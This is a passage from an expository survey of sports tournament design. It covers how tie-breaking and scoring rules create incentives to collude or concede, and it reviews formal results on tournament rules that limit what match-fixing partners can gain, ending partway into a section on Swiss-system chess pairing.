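This may be changing how clubs play throughout the season. Csató and Winkelmann report that draws made up 23% of matches in the 21 seasons of the old format and 15% in the first two seasons of the new one. In their simulations, a win became more valuable relative to a draw, and a defeat did less harm. About half of this shift came from the new qualifying places and half from replacing the groups with a single table.

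Csató and Winkelmann acknowledge that two seasons are too few to show that the format caused the drop. The Conference League results from that December evening are another reason for some caution. According to the model, both clubs should have attacked in seven of the 18 matches, but four of those seven ended in draws.

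## Tie-breaking and scoring rules in team sports

In a group of four, teams often play only three matches each, so two or three of them may finish level on points. Football separates them by goal difference or by head-to-head results. Goal difference is a team's goals scored minus goals conceded over all its matches. Head-to-head rules use only the matches among the tied teams, comparing points, then goal difference, then goals scored. UEFA puts head-to-head results first. FIFA put goal difference first until the 2026 World Cup, when it switched to head-to-head results, which left more of the last group matches with nothing at stake.

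Within a single group, neither rule rewards a defeat, but they differ in how much they leave open before the last round.

With one match left in its 2020/21 Nations League group, France was three points ahead of Portugal. It had drawn 0–0 with Portugal at home and won 1–0 away. Suppose France had then lost 1–0 to Sweden while Portugal beat Croatia 1–0.

| Team | Points with one match left | Goal difference | Final points | Final goal difference | Place by head-to-head | Place by goal difference |
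|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 13 | +5 | 13 | +4 | 1st | 2nd |
| Portugal | 10 | +7 | 13 | +8 | 2nd | 1st |
| Sweden | 3 | −6 | 6 | −5 | 3rd | 3rd |
| Croatia | 3 | −6 | 3 | −7 | 4th | 4th |

Under UEFA's tie-breaking rule, France had won the group and Portugal was certain of second place before the last round began. If goal difference had been the first tie-breaker, both teams would still have had something to play for.

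In *How to avoid uncompetitive games?*, Csató (2022) simulated each of the four top-level groups of the 2022/23 Nations League a million times. Teams in these groups play each other twice. When head-to-head results were the first tie-breaker, each of the two middle places was already settled with one round left in about 10–20% of cases. Putting goal difference first lowered this share by 3.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

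Breaking ties by goal difference instead of head-to-head results has only a small practical benefit. Csató simulated the last round for middle-ranked teams whose place was already settled under the head-to-head rule. Under goal difference, they finished in a different place only about 5% of the time. A coach who is 95% sure of the team's final place may still rest players.

### Denmark against Sweden

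Head-to-head rules can also let two teams eliminate a third. At the 2004 European Championship, where the top two in each group advanced, Denmark and Sweden met in the last round with four points each. At the same time, Italy, with two points, played Bulgaria, which had none. Italy had already drawn 0–0 with Denmark and 1–1 with Sweden.

If Denmark and Sweden drew and Italy won, all three would have five points and every match among them would have been a draw, so goals scored in those matches would decide their ranking.

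| Denmark v Sweden | Denmark's goals | Sweden's goals | Italy's goals | If Italy beats Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Denmark is out |
| 1–1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Further tie-breaks separate Denmark and Italy |
| 2–2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Italy is out |

A draw of 2–2 or higher between Denmark and Sweden would eliminate Italy whatever its result. Italian reporters raised this before the match, and Sweden's co-coach, Lars Lagerbäck, answered that 2–2 was a very unusual result. The match ended 2–2, so Italy went out despite beating Bulgaria 2–1. Both Scandinavian teams denied any arrangement.

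With these scores, Italy would also have gone out on goal difference, with +1 to Denmark's +2. But under that rule, a three-goal win over Bulgaria would have put Italy through, whatever the score of a draw between the other two teams.

### Where head-to-head rules invite collusion

Csató (2022), in *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion*, worked out every case of this kind for groups of four in which the last two matches kick off together. The tie-break matters only if exactly three teams can finish level and two of them meet in the last round. That leaves five situations:

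| Points before the last round | Match at risk | Result that suits both teams | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 3, 0 | 6 v 3 | The team on 3 wins by a suitable score | The top two places |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 4 v 4 | High-scoring draw | The top two places |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 v 1 | The team on 1 wins by a suitable score | The top two places, if the other match is a draw |
| 6, 3, 3, 0 | 3 v 0 | The team on 0 wins by a suitable score | Second and third, if the leader wins the other match |
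| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1 v 1 | High-scoring draw | Second and third, if the leader wins the other match |

Where the suitable result is a win, the team that it shuts out must also have a goal difference of zero or less.

In simulations of the six groups of Euro 2024, the head-to-head rule raised the probability of a match open to collusion by 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points per group, regardless of match order. That is a little less than one extra case per tournament.

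Many of these cases would be harmless. In the first row, which is the most common, the leader would have to accept a loss when a draw would win it the group. Five points are almost always enough at a European Championship, where four of the six third-placed teams advance, so teams seldom have reason to agree on a result that secures the top two places. Csató worries more about the fourth row, which occurred at Euro 2020. Belgium had six points, Russia and Finland three each, and Denmark none. If Denmark beat Russia 2–1 and Finland lost to Belgium, as it did, both Denmark and Russia would finish above Finland.

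The case in the first row occurred at the 2017 European Under-21 Championship, where only the three group winners and the best runner-up advanced. Before the last round, Germany had six points, Italy and the Czech Republic three each, and Denmark none. Slovakia had finished second in another group with six points and a goal difference of +3. A 4–2 win for Italy over Germany would have sent both teams through at Slovakia's expense, whatever happened in the other match.

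Italy won only 1–0. Because Denmark beat the Czechs, that result put both teams through, and Slovakia was eliminated despite having as many points as Italy and a better goal difference. Slovakia's prime minister wrote to UEFA to ask for rules that favoured "a sportsmanlike performance instead of unfair agreements". The score is poor evidence of an agreement, though, because a 1–0 win would not have been enough for Italy if the Czechs had won. Three teams would then have had six points, and Italy would have finished third on goals scored and conceded in the matches between them.

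The same group shows another weakness of head-to-head rules. Italy beat Germany 1–0 and finished above it because Denmark beat the Czechs, but would have finished below it if the Czechs had won. The ranking of Italy and Germany therefore depended on a match between two other teams, which violates Rubinstein's third condition. By goal difference, Germany (+4) would have ranked above Italy (+1) either way. A 2014 study by Berker, cited by Csató, found that such reversals are significantly more common when head-to-head results are the first tie-breaker.

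### What speaks for head-to-head results

When two teams are level on points, most supporters would find it natural to rank the winner of their match higher. Goal difference can put the loser first because it scored more heavily against a weak team. For each pair of neighbouring places in Csató's simulated Nations League groups, the two teams were level on points and ranked differently by head-to-head results and goal difference in 1.8% to 3.8% of cases. He considers these disagreements less serious than the loss of competitive matches. But his groups contained no very weak team, and a group with one would probably produce more disagreements.

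Goal difference also rewards a team for adding goals to a match it has already won. *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (2026), a study of how to rank American college teams, describes the same incentive in any system that counts margins and discusses capping the margin as a remedy. A lower cap weakens the incentive more but also discards more information about how strong the teams are.

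When goal difference breaks ties, a team with nothing left to play for may defend badly and let its opponent win by the margin needed to overtake another team. Under a head-to-head rule, the extra goals don't affect a tie between two teams.

For a group of four that plays each match once, the evidence still favours goal difference over head-to-head results as a tie-breaker, because head-to-head results can decide too much of the final ranking after only two rounds. The choice of tie-breaker matters less in a long league season, where three-way ties at the end are rarer and each match has less effect on the final ranking.

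### A goal that counts double

The scoring rule was at fault in the 1994 match between Barbados and Grenada. Before the match, Grenada had three points and a goal difference of +2, while Barbados had no points and a goal difference of −1. Grenada's lead came partly from the same rule, because it had beaten Puerto Rico 2–0 with a golden goal, an extra-time goal that ended the match and counted double.

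| Score after 90 minutes | What follows | Who goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Barbados ahead by two or more | – | Barbados |
| Barbados ahead by one | – | Grenada, on goal difference |
| Level | Extra time, in which the next goal counts double | Whichever team scores it |
| Grenada ahead | – | Grenada |

Barbados was therefore better off drawing than leading by one goal. If each team scores 1.5 goals per 90 minutes on average, Barbados had about a 5% chance of scoring again in normal time when it led 2–1 with three minutes left. It would have had about a 30% chance of scoring first in thirty minutes of extra time. In the 87th minute, the defender Terry Sealey and the goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other before Sealey scored an own goal. Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, said afterwards that he felt cheated and that whoever invented the rules belonged in a madhouse.

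If a golden goal counts as m goals, a team leading by k can concede k to force extra time, then score and win by m. This improves its margin only if m is greater than k. An ordinary golden goal counts as one, so a leading team cannot gain this way. If a golden goal counts as two, a team that leads by one but needs to win by two has a reason to give up its lead.

Extra time without a golden goal has the same fault, because a team can build up a lead of any size. That is why the Philippine basketball player shot at his own basket in 2014 to force extra time. Organisers can fix this by letting group matches end level, or by counting only the score at the end of normal time in the table.

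Scoring rules create a problem when a team can get the chance to score a more valuable goal by conceding one. Unequal goal values are not harmful in themselves, since in every points system a goal that turns a draw into a win is worth more than one that extends a lead.

The NHL awards two points for a win, one for a defeat in overtime and none for a defeat in regulation time. The teams therefore share two points if a game ends in regulation time and three if it goes to overtime. Neither team gains by conceding, but two teams that are level in the last few minutes both have a reason to play safe until overtime. *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports* names the NHL as a league to which its analysis of attacking and defending would apply.

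### Net run rate in cricket

In limited-overs cricket, each side bats once for a fixed number of overs (sets of six balls). The usual tie-break is net run rate, the runs a team scores per over minus the runs it concedes per over across the group stage. The side that bats second stops as soon as it passes the other side's total, so a strong side can choose how slowly to score the runs it needs.

At the 1999 cricket World Cup, Australia batted slowly against the West Indies to help them qualify. Australia had to win this last group match to reach the next stage, the Super Six. Teams carried forward their points from matches against other qualifiers, and Australia had lost to New Zealand, so it would start two points better off if the West Indies qualified instead. A slow chase would do the least damage to the West Indies' run rate. According to Wisden (2024), the Australians admitted to batting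 slowly for this reason.

The plan failed because New Zealand won its last match by a large margin. Australia, New Zealand and the West Indies all finished on six points, with net run rates of 0.73, 0.58 and 0.50, and only two of them could advance. On those figures, the West Indies would have overtaken New Zealand if Australia had taken about six and a half more overs to complete its chase.

The motive came from the carry-over rule, as it did for Poland's handball team in 2014. Carrying over the points from all group matches would have removed that motive. Changing the tie-break to head-to-head results would not have directly separated the three teams, because each had beaten one of the other two.

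A similar incentive arose at the 2024 T20 World Cup, although no points or run rates carried forward to the next stage, the Super Eights. Australia had already qualified and had Scotland left to play. England and Scotland could finish level on five points, so a narrow Australian win might keep Scotland's run rate above England's and eliminate England. The Australian bowler Josh Hazlewood said that eliminating England was in his team's "best interest", but that the confidence from winning well was almost more important (McGlashan, 2024, *Marsh could face ban if Australia manipulate Scotland result*). His teammate Pat Cummins then insisted that Hazlewood had been joking (Bruce, *Josh Hazlewood's England comments were a joke*).

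By the day of the match, England could advance simply by beating Namibia if Scotland lost, and both happened. A head-to-head tie-breaker would not have helped either, because rain had washed out England's match against Scotland.

### Can punishment replace design?

The International Cricket Council prohibits such tactics in Article 2.11 of its *Code of Conduct for Players and Player Support Personnel* (2023), which forbids any attempt to manipulate a match for "inappropriate strategic or tactical reasons". Its notes mention deliberately losing a group match to affect other teams' standings, and add that the article might also cover manipulating net run rate. The captain is held responsible, and the penalty is a fine of 50% to 100% of the match fee or up to two suspension points. Two points would have kept Australia's captain, Mitchell Marsh, out of two of the three Super Eight matches.

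The match referee must be "comfortably satisfied" that the offence took place, which is hard to establish when a side has batted cautiously. McGlashan thought only an obvious change of tempo by a dominant team would reveal the offence. Australia was also considering resting players against Scotland, which would have weakened the team without breaking the rule.

Even if the referee finds the captain guilty, the code does not allow the result to change, so the team keeps whatever it gained. A side that feared England enough might accept losing its captain for two matches.

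Punishment also depends on how obvious the offence is. The London badminton pairs were easy to punish because they lost so blatantly, and a subtler pair would probably have escaped.

FIFA cleared Barbados because the team had broken no rule. That seems right, since the organisers' rule rewarded conceding a goal. In an article that Rin quotes, the computer scientists Jason Hartline and Robert Kleinberg say organisers have a duty to write rules that never reward a defeat.

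Whenever more than one team advances from a group, a strong team may prefer that a weak one advance with it, and no tie-break removes that preference. This, rather than a carry-over rule or a badly drawn bracket, gave Australia's cricketers a reason to want England out in 2024. Unless only one team advances, the only protection is a conduct rule. Such a rule may have some effect on what teams are willing to admit, since the Australians of 1999 spoke openly about their slow chase, while those of 2024 disowned the idea within days.

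## Match-fixing between partners and the limits of any rule

Two partners can gain by fixing the match between them even under a monotone rule. A company may sponsor two teams in an eSports event, or a country may enter two badminton pairs, without caring much which of them wins the title. Quick draws between Soviet chess players also raised suspicions of match-fixing. Since 2009, computer scientists have studied how much a tournament rule can limit partners' gains from fixing matches.

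### Three teams in a circle

This section uses the same model as the formal definition of monotonicity. Each of n teams plays every other team once, with no draws, and a rule uses the list of results T to give each team i a probability r_i(T) of winning the title. Partners can change only the results of matches among themselves.

The rule also has to be fair. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, since nobody can manipulate a lottery among all the teams that ignores the results. The usual minimum is Condorcet consistency, which means that a team that beats every other team (a Condorcet winner) always wins the title.

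Let S be a coalition (a group of partners) with at most k teams, and let r_S(T) be the sum of its members' chances of winning the title under the match results T. A rule is k-SNM-α ("k-strongly non-manipulable at probability α") if r_S(T′) − r_S(T) ≤ α for every such coalition and for every T and T′ that differ only in matches between members of S. Under such a rule, a coalition of up to k teams that fixes matches between its members can't raise its joint chance of the title by more than α.

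Three teams are enough to show that α cannot be zero for pairs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the rule gives them chances a, b and c, which add up to 1. Any pair can make one of its members unbeaten by reversing the match between them:

- If C throws its match to A, then A is unbeaten. The joint chance of A and C rises from a + c to 1, a gain of b.
- If A throws its match to B, then B is unbeaten, and A and B gain c.
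- If B throws its match to C, then C is unbeaten, and B and C gain a.

The three gains add up to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. Adding teams does not lower this minimum, because the extra teams may all have lost to A, B and C. Giving those teams some chance of the title would only increase what the pairs could gain.

Altman, Procaccia and Tennenholtz showed in 2009 that no rule without a lottery can be Condorcet-consistent and also prevent every pair from gaining by fixing their match. When three players beat each other in a circle, a Condorcet-consistent rule without a lottery has to name one of them champion. The other two can then fix their match so that one of them beats everyone and is certain to take the title. Altman and Kleinberg extended the result to rules with a lottery in 2010.

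Both papers still require that teams cannot gain by fixing matches among themselves, but they relax fairness. The 2009 paper requires only that every team win the title under some set of results, and gives a rule that works for any number of teams except three. The 2010 paper guarantees an unbeaten team at least a 2/n chance of the title. One simple rule that achieves this draws a match at random and gives the title to its winner. An unbeaten team has won n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 matches, so its chance is 2/n. A coalition gains nothing by fixing matches among its members, because one of them wins each of those matches anyway. Under this rule, an unbeaten team in a league of twenty would win the title only 10% of the time.

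Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg considered this unacceptable for a sport. In *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, they required Condorcet consistency, used the circle to prove the bound of 1/3, and looked for a rule that reaches it.

A league table does far worse than 1/3. Suppose nineteen teams each win nine matches and lose nine, with every team beating the next nine in a circle. However the league breaks the tie, some pair of neighbours in the circle has a joint chance of at most 2/19 of winning the league. If the earlier team throws its match against the other, the other finishes alone at the top with ten wins, and the pair's joint chance rises by at least 89 percentage points. Ranking by wins never rewards a single team for losing, but it is close to the worst possible rule when two teams work together.

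### Rules that reach the bound

Schneider and colleagues found that an ordinary knockout with a random draw reaches the bound of 1/3. Two later rules do so as well.

In Randomized King of the Hill, a team that has beaten all the other remaining teams wins the title. If no team has done so, the organisers pick a remaining team at random, eliminate it and every team it beat, and repeat. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, designed this rule so that a clearly inferior team never wins. A team is clearly inferior if another team beat both it and every team it beat.

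In Randomized Death Match, the organisers draw two remaining teams at random, eliminate the loser of their match, and repeat this until one team is left. It comes from *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021).

In an example with four teams, A beat B and C, B beat C and D, C beat D, and D beat A.

| Team | Teams it beat | Random knockout | King of the Hill | Death Match |
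|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 66.7% | 50% | 50% |
| B | C, D | 33.3% | 25% | 27.8% |
| C | D | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| D | A | 0% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Joint gain if D throws its match to A | | 33.3 points | 25 points | 33.3 points |

The knockout has three possible draws. If A opens against B or C, it wins that match, avoids D and wins the title. If A opens against D, it loses, and B beats C and then D.

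In Death Match, each of the six possible matches is equally likely to be played first. If D loses to B or C, A wins because it beats both remaining teams. If A loses to D, B wins. The other three matches eliminate B or C and leave three teams that each beat one of the others and lose to the other, so each has a 1/3 chance of winning. A's chance is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 3 × 1/3)/6, or 50%.

If D throws its match, A is unbeaten and wins under all three rules. Otherwise, Death Match gives C a small chance of winning even though C lost to B and to A, the only team that beat B, a flaw that King of the Hill avoids.

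For the random knockout, the proof of the 1/3 bound matches each harmful draw, meaning one in which the fix helps, with two draws in which it does not. Suppose j would beat i but might throw the match. The fix can help only if the draw brings i and j together and j, after beating i, would lose to somebody later. Let k be the last team on j's route to the title that would beat j. If the organisers swap i's part of the draw with k's, j loses to k before it can reach i. If they swap j's part with k's, j can meet i only at a stage after which j would beat everyone left, so if the two meet at all, the pair wins the title without a fix. Some smaller swaps ensure that no two harmful draws lead to the same harmless one, so at most a third of all draws are harmful. In the example, the only harmful draw has A opening against D, and the two swaps produce the other two draws.

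Death Match has a simpler argument. The fix matters only if the organisers draw the match between the two partners while some outsider that beat one of them is still in. At that point there are always at least two other matches, equally likely to come up, that would have made the fix irrelevant:

- If outsiders hold two or more wins over the partners, any of those matches would have eliminated a partner, and the partners would never have met.
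- If outsiders hold only one such win, the outsider x that beat one partner lost to the other. The match between x and the partner it beat would have eliminated that partner. The match between x and the other partner would have eliminated x, after which one of the partners was sure to win.

The partners' own match is therefore the one that comes up at most a third of the time.

### Larger coalitions

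Schneider and colleagues extended the circle to coalitions of k teams. They place 2k − 1 teams in a circle, where each team beats the next k − 1 and loses to the k − 1 before it. Any team can form a coalition with the k − 1 teams that beat it, and together they can make that team unbeaten. There are 2k − 1 such coalitions, and every team belongs to k of them, so the coalitions' combined chances of winning add up to at most k. At least one coalition therefore has a chance of at most k/(2k − 1), which it can raise to 1 by making its team unbeaten. Its gain is at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for two partners, 2/5 for three, and approaches 1/2 as k grows.

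They conjectured that some rule reaches this bound for every k. Schvartzman and colleagues disproved the conjecture with a rule based on a game like rock-paper-scissors. Two players each secretly pick a team from the tournament, and the player whose team beat the other's wins. The game has exactly one best random strategy, and under the rule each team wins the tournament with the probability that this strategy picks it. A team and all the teams that beat it always have a combined chance of at least 1/2. If they had less, a player could pick that team and win more often than lose against the best strategy, which is impossible. A coalition therefore cannot gain more than 1/2 by making one of its members unbeaten.

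A coalition can gain in other ways, though. Schvartzman and colleagues proved that if any rule limits every coalition to a gain of at most 1/2, this one does. They then found a six-team tournament in which three partners could raise their joint chance of winning under this rule from 4/9 to 1, a gain of more than 1/2. No rule can therefore guarantee that limit. By their count, the guarantee is impossible for coalitions of up to 939 teams in a tournament of 1,878, and it may already be impossible for smaller ones. They acknowledge that no real tournament will have such a coalition. A computer search of small tournaments would never have found the failure.

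The same game leads to a rule under which no coalition, whatever its size, can raise its joint chance of winning by more than 2/3. If nobody is unbeaten, the organisers use the game's probabilities two-thirds of the time and draw lots among all the teams otherwise. A coalition that can make one of its members unbeaten already has a joint chance of at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so it gains at most 2/3. Any other coalition can influence the result only when the game's probabilities are used, so it also gains at most 2/3. But the rule isn't monotone, which means a single team might raise its own chance by losing. No sport should accept that to stop conspiracies of hundreds of teams.

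Dinev and Weinberg (2023), in *Tight Bounds on 3-Team Manipulations in Randomized Death Match*, found that three partners can raise the chance that one of them wins under Death Match by at most 31/60, or about 52 percentage points. This maximum occurs in a tournament with only five teams. They also considered a sponsor that enters many copies of one team, all with the same results against outsiders. Unless the original team was unbeaten, the chance that one of the copies wins falls towards zero as their number grows.

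Mikšaník, Schvartzman and Soukup (2024), in *On Approximately Strategy-Proof Tournament Rules for Collusions of Size at Least Three*, lowered the limit for three partners to 1/2 with a monotone rule that still limits pairs to 1/3. Their rule looks for teams that are close to being unbeaten. A team with one loss and the team that beat it form a pair that could produce an unbeaten champion, and a team with two losses and the two that beat it form such a trio. If there is an unbeaten team, it wins. Otherwise, the chances depend on which of these groups exist:

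| Groups that could make a member unbeaten | Chances of the title |
|---|---|
| Two or three pairs, which always contain three teams in all | 1/3 for each of the three |
| One pair | 1/3 for each of the two, 1/9 for each other team in a trio, and an equal share of the rest for everybody else |
| Trios only | 1/6 for each team in a trio, and an equal share of the rest for everybody else |
| None | The same for every team |

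The last row would be hard to explain to spectators. If every team in a league of twenty had lost at least three of its nineteen matches, the bottom team would have the same 5% chance as the top one.

For larger coalitions, Mikšaník and colleagues generalised the random knockout by replacing two-team matches with groups of d teams. An unbeaten team advances from its group; otherwise, the organisers draw lots within the group. These rules are monotone, and for every coalition size up to d they keep the gain in the partners' joint chance of winning below 100 percentage points, however many teams enter. The guarantees are weak, since the limit is about 81 points for three partners with groups of five and 90 for four partners with groups of seven.

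| Size of the coalition | No rule can limit the gain to less than | Best limit known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Any size | slightly more than 1/2 | 2/3, with a rule that is not monotone |

### Uncertain results and several prizes

The model assumes that the partners know how every match would end, but Schneider and colleagues showed that the limits still hold when the partners are uncertain. A tournament with uncertain results is a weighted average of tournaments with fixed results, so if the partners can gain at most α in each of those, they can gain at most α on average. This is true even if results depend on one another, as when a team has a good day and wins everything.

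But the bound of 1/3 assumes that results are certain. Suppose instead that each team in the circle of three beats the next with probability p, and that a lottery with equal chances decides the title if nobody is unbeaten. If everybody plays honestly, any two partners have a joint chance of 2/3 of winning the title, by symmetry. If C throws its match to A, A wins the title by beating B, with probability p. If A loses to B but C beats B, the lottery gives the title to A or C two-thirds of the time. Their joint chance is therefore p + (1 − p)² × 2/3.

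| Chance that the favourite wins each match | Partners' joint chance, honest play | With a thrown match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 points |
| 60% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 4 points |
| 75% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 33.3 points |

So partners in closely contested sports can gain much less than the theory allows. Schneider and colleagues left open whether another format does better than the random knockout when every match could end in an upset.

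The gain also depends on how the organisers divide the prizes. In *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes*, Dale, Fielding and colleagues (2022) studied rules that rank all the teams and pay prize money by rank. In one case, the prizes fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last, so three teams compete for prizes of 1, 1/2 and 0. In the circle where A is certain to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each team expects 1/2, so A and C expect 1 between them. If C throws its match to A, then A finishes first, B second and C last, and A and C still have 1 between them. When the champion takes everything, C loses less than A gains, so the pair comes out ahead.

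### How much a partner gives up

The limits above assume that partners don't care which of them wins the title. Altman and Kleinberg also studied the opposite extreme, in which no team will give up any of its own chance to help another. They found monotone, Condorcet-consistent rules under which two such teams never have a reason to fix a match between them.

Most real partners are probably somewhere between completely selfish and fully cooperative. The winner may not share the prize money as promised, and the loser risks a ban and damage to its reputation. In *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities*, Pennock, Schvartzman and Xue (2024) note that teams collude less often than the impossibility results suggest they could. They measure selfishness with a number λ. A team throws a match only if the pair's joint gain is more than λ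 times the team's own loss, so its partner must gain more than λ + 1 times what the team loses. At λ = 0 the team cares only about the pair, and as λ grows it becomes completely selfish. The aim is to find a rule that deters fixing even when λ is small.

The circle also gives a bound here. In its three fixes, the partners who benefit gain 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c, which add up to 2, and the partners who lose give up a, b and c, which add up to 1. So in at least one fix, one partner gains at least twice what the other gives up, and no Condorcet-consistent rule works for λ below 1.

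Pennock and colleagues found that every rule studied up to then needed λ to grow with the number of teams, or failed for any λ. The problem arises when a strong team beats everyone except the weakest team, which loses to everyone else, as with A and D in the four-team example. With n teams, Death Match gives the strong team a 1 − 2/n chance of winning the tournament and the weak team a 2/(n(n − 1)) chance. With twenty teams, these are 90% and about 0.5%. By losing to its partner on purpose, the weak team gives up about half a percentage point and raises its partner's chance by ten points, a ratio of 19 to 1. In a random knockout, the weak team has no chance of winning, so it gives up nothing.

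A rule can avoid this only by rewarding the weak team generously for its one win. Using a computer, Pennock and colleagues found rules that work at λ = 1 for up to six teams. For the four-team example, one of these rules gives A, B, C and D chances of 4/9, 2/9, 0 and 3/9. D's chance is larger than B's, although B won twice as many matches and beat D. This is hard to defend as a judgement of who played best, but D would lose 3/9 by throwing its match, while A could gain only 5/9.

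*Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Teams with a Constant Degree of Selfishness* (Pennock, Schoepflin and Wang, 2025) gives the first rule that works for any number of teams with a fixed λ, although that λ is 11. The rule builds on a simpler one in which each win doubles a team's weight and a team's chance is proportional to its weight. A team with one loss has weight 1. At most three teams can have just one loss, and the weights of all the others then add up to less than 1/2, so a team with one loss always has a chance of at least 1/3.5. A pair that fixes its match to make such a team unbeaten can therefore multiply its joint chance by at most 3.5.

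This led them to a separate measure, the largest factor by which a coalition can multiply its joint chance of winning. A limit on this factor protects against gains that are small in percentage points but large relative to the coalition's original chance. In the four-team example, C and D have no chance in the random knockout. If C throws its match to D, D wins the title whenever the two meet in the first round, so their joint chance rises from 0 to 1/3. No finite factor can bound this increase, even though the random knockout is the best possible rule when gains are counted in percentage points.

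The simpler rule still gives the weakest team almost nothing for beating the strongest. To give teams credit for beating strong opponents, Pennock and colleagues added to each team's score the weights of the teams it has beaten. They proved that with this change and λ = 11, no pair has a reason to fix a match.

In September 2026, Ding and colleagues improved both results. They proved that no pair can multiply its joint chance by more than 3/2 under Death Match. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a smaller factor, because some pair in the circle has a joint chance of at most 2/3 and can raise it to 1. If C throws its match to D in the four-team example, their joint chance under Death Match rises from 2/9 to 1/3, a factor of exactly 3/2.

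The proof is by induction on the number of teams. If the first match eliminates an outsider, the partners are in the same position in a smaller tournament, where the limit already holds. If an outsider eliminates one of the partners, the result between them no longer matters. Fixing the partners' match makes an immediate difference only if that match is played first. Ding and colleagues show that the partners' gains after the other possible first matches are always far enough below the limit to offset this difference.

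They also designed a rule that works at λ = 2. Each additional win triples a team's weight, and a team again gets credit for the teams it has beaten, plus a bonus for beating a team that has lost only once. It is still unknown whether any rule for more than six teams can reach λ = 1.

| What the rule limits | Best possible limit is at least | Best rule known |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added to the pair's joint chance | 33.3 | 33.3 (random knockout, King of the Hill, Death Match) |
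| Factor by which the joint chance rises | 1.5 | 1.5 (Death Match) |
| Partner's gain for each point the loser gives up | 2 | 3 (the rule with λ = 2) |

Ding and colleagues show how the measures are related. A rule that works at λ limits the factor to 1 + λ, and a limit of δ on the factor limits the gain to (δ − 1)/δ. The limit of 3/2 on the factor for Death Match therefore implies the older limit of 1/3 on the gain. For the new rule, λ = 2 limits the factor to 3, which guarantees only that a pair gains no more than 2/3.

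Suppose one team in a very large league beats everyone except one opponent, and all the others have equal records against each other. The new rule gives the leader a chance of about 13% and the team that beat it about 29%, and splits the other 58% evenly across the league. If the two fix their match so that the leader wins it, the leader is certain to win the league, and their joint chance rises by 58 percentage points. The rule deters rivals from doing this because the loser gives up its 29% chance, but that loss would not deter a sponsor who owns both teams. Such a sponsor would gain much less from the fix under Death Match. Which rule is better depends on whether the organisers worry more about sponsors with two teams or about rivals making a deal.

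### Could a sport use these rules?

A league seems unlikely to play a full season and then give its leader a 13% chance of the title. The rules that score best on λ decide most seasons largely by lottery, because spreading the chances over many teams leaves little at stake between any two of them. Death Match would be easier to stage, since only the matches drawn have to be played, and nineteen would be enough for twenty teams. But some teams would play many matches and others hardly any, and a team first drawn for the last match could take the title with a single win.

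The random knockout is the exception, because sports already use it. Sixteen teams need 15 matches instead of the 120 in a round robin, and spectators accept the result. But a good team can be eliminated after one bad day. Schvartzman and colleagues mention Spain, which won the 2010 World Cup after losing its opening match to Switzerland, a team that did not get past the group stage. In a plain knockout, that loss would have eliminated Spain.

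The limit of 1/3 also depends on keeping the draw secret. In the four-team example, once everyone knows that A opens against D, B will win the tournament if the two partners play honestly, but A will win it if D throws the match. The partners' gain is three times what it was before the draw. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish the bracket as late as possible, though they admit this would hurt athletes, fans and ticket sales. They suggest it would be practical in Olympic taekwondo, where each event takes place at one venue on one day. Drawing each round only after the previous one has finished would work in the same way.

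Even then, a gain of up to a third of an Olympic title is large. Schneider and colleagues conclude that, whatever the format, penalties may have to roughly match the value of a gold medal to deter partners from fixing matches.

The model also leaves out much of what gives teams a reason to collude in practice. It has no draws or goal difference, so it cannot describe the 1982 match between West Germany and Austria, which most of these papers cite as their motivation. Both teams in that match wanted to advance from their group, not to help one of them win a single title. The model also has only one stage and requires every pair of teams to play. Ding and colleagues suggest studying tournaments with incomplete schedules in future work. Condorcet consistency would need a new definition there, because two teams can both finish unbeaten without having met.

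### Thrown matches in double elimination

Some organisers find a plain knockout too harsh and use double elimination, in which a team that loses for the first time moves to a losers' bracket and goes out only after a second defeat. The winner of that bracket meets the unbeaten team in the final and has to beat it twice. Unlike a plain knockout, this format can reward a team for losing even if it has no partner to collude with.

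Suppose eight teams play a first round of A against B, C against D, E against F, and G against H. To avoid repeat matches, teams that lose in the second round play opponents from the other half of the draw in the losers' bracket. A beats everyone except C, and C beats everyone except B and F. Among the others, E beats F, G beats H, and F beats H.

| | If A beats B | If A throws the match to B |
|---|---|---|
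| Second round | C beats A | B beats C |
| Losers' bracket | A wins all its matches | F eliminates C, and A wins all its matches |
| Final | C beats A | A beats its opponent twice |
| Champion | C | A |

If A loses its first match, B takes its place against C, the only team that A cannot beat. C loses to B, drops into the losers' bracket, and loses to F before it can meet A. A has to win more matches this way, but it can win all of them.

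A real team could rarely be so sure of the other results, and an extra defeat leaves it no room for a mistake. Throwing a match is less risky when two partners meet early in the winners' bracket of a double-elimination tournament. The one that loses on purpose can still win the title, whereas in a plain knockout it would be eliminated.

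## Pairing in Swiss-system chess and the deliberate early loss

In double elimination, a team that loses its first match meets different opponents from then on. In the Swiss system, any result can change a player's later opponents, so the argument that losing on purpose can't help in a points table no longer applies.

### How the Dutch system pairs players

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) publishes several sets of pairing rules, and most major tournaments use its Dutch system. FIDE (2025) revised this system, effective February 2026. The organisers number the players by rating before the first round. In each round, they divide the players into score groups, so that all players with the same score are in the same group. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point.

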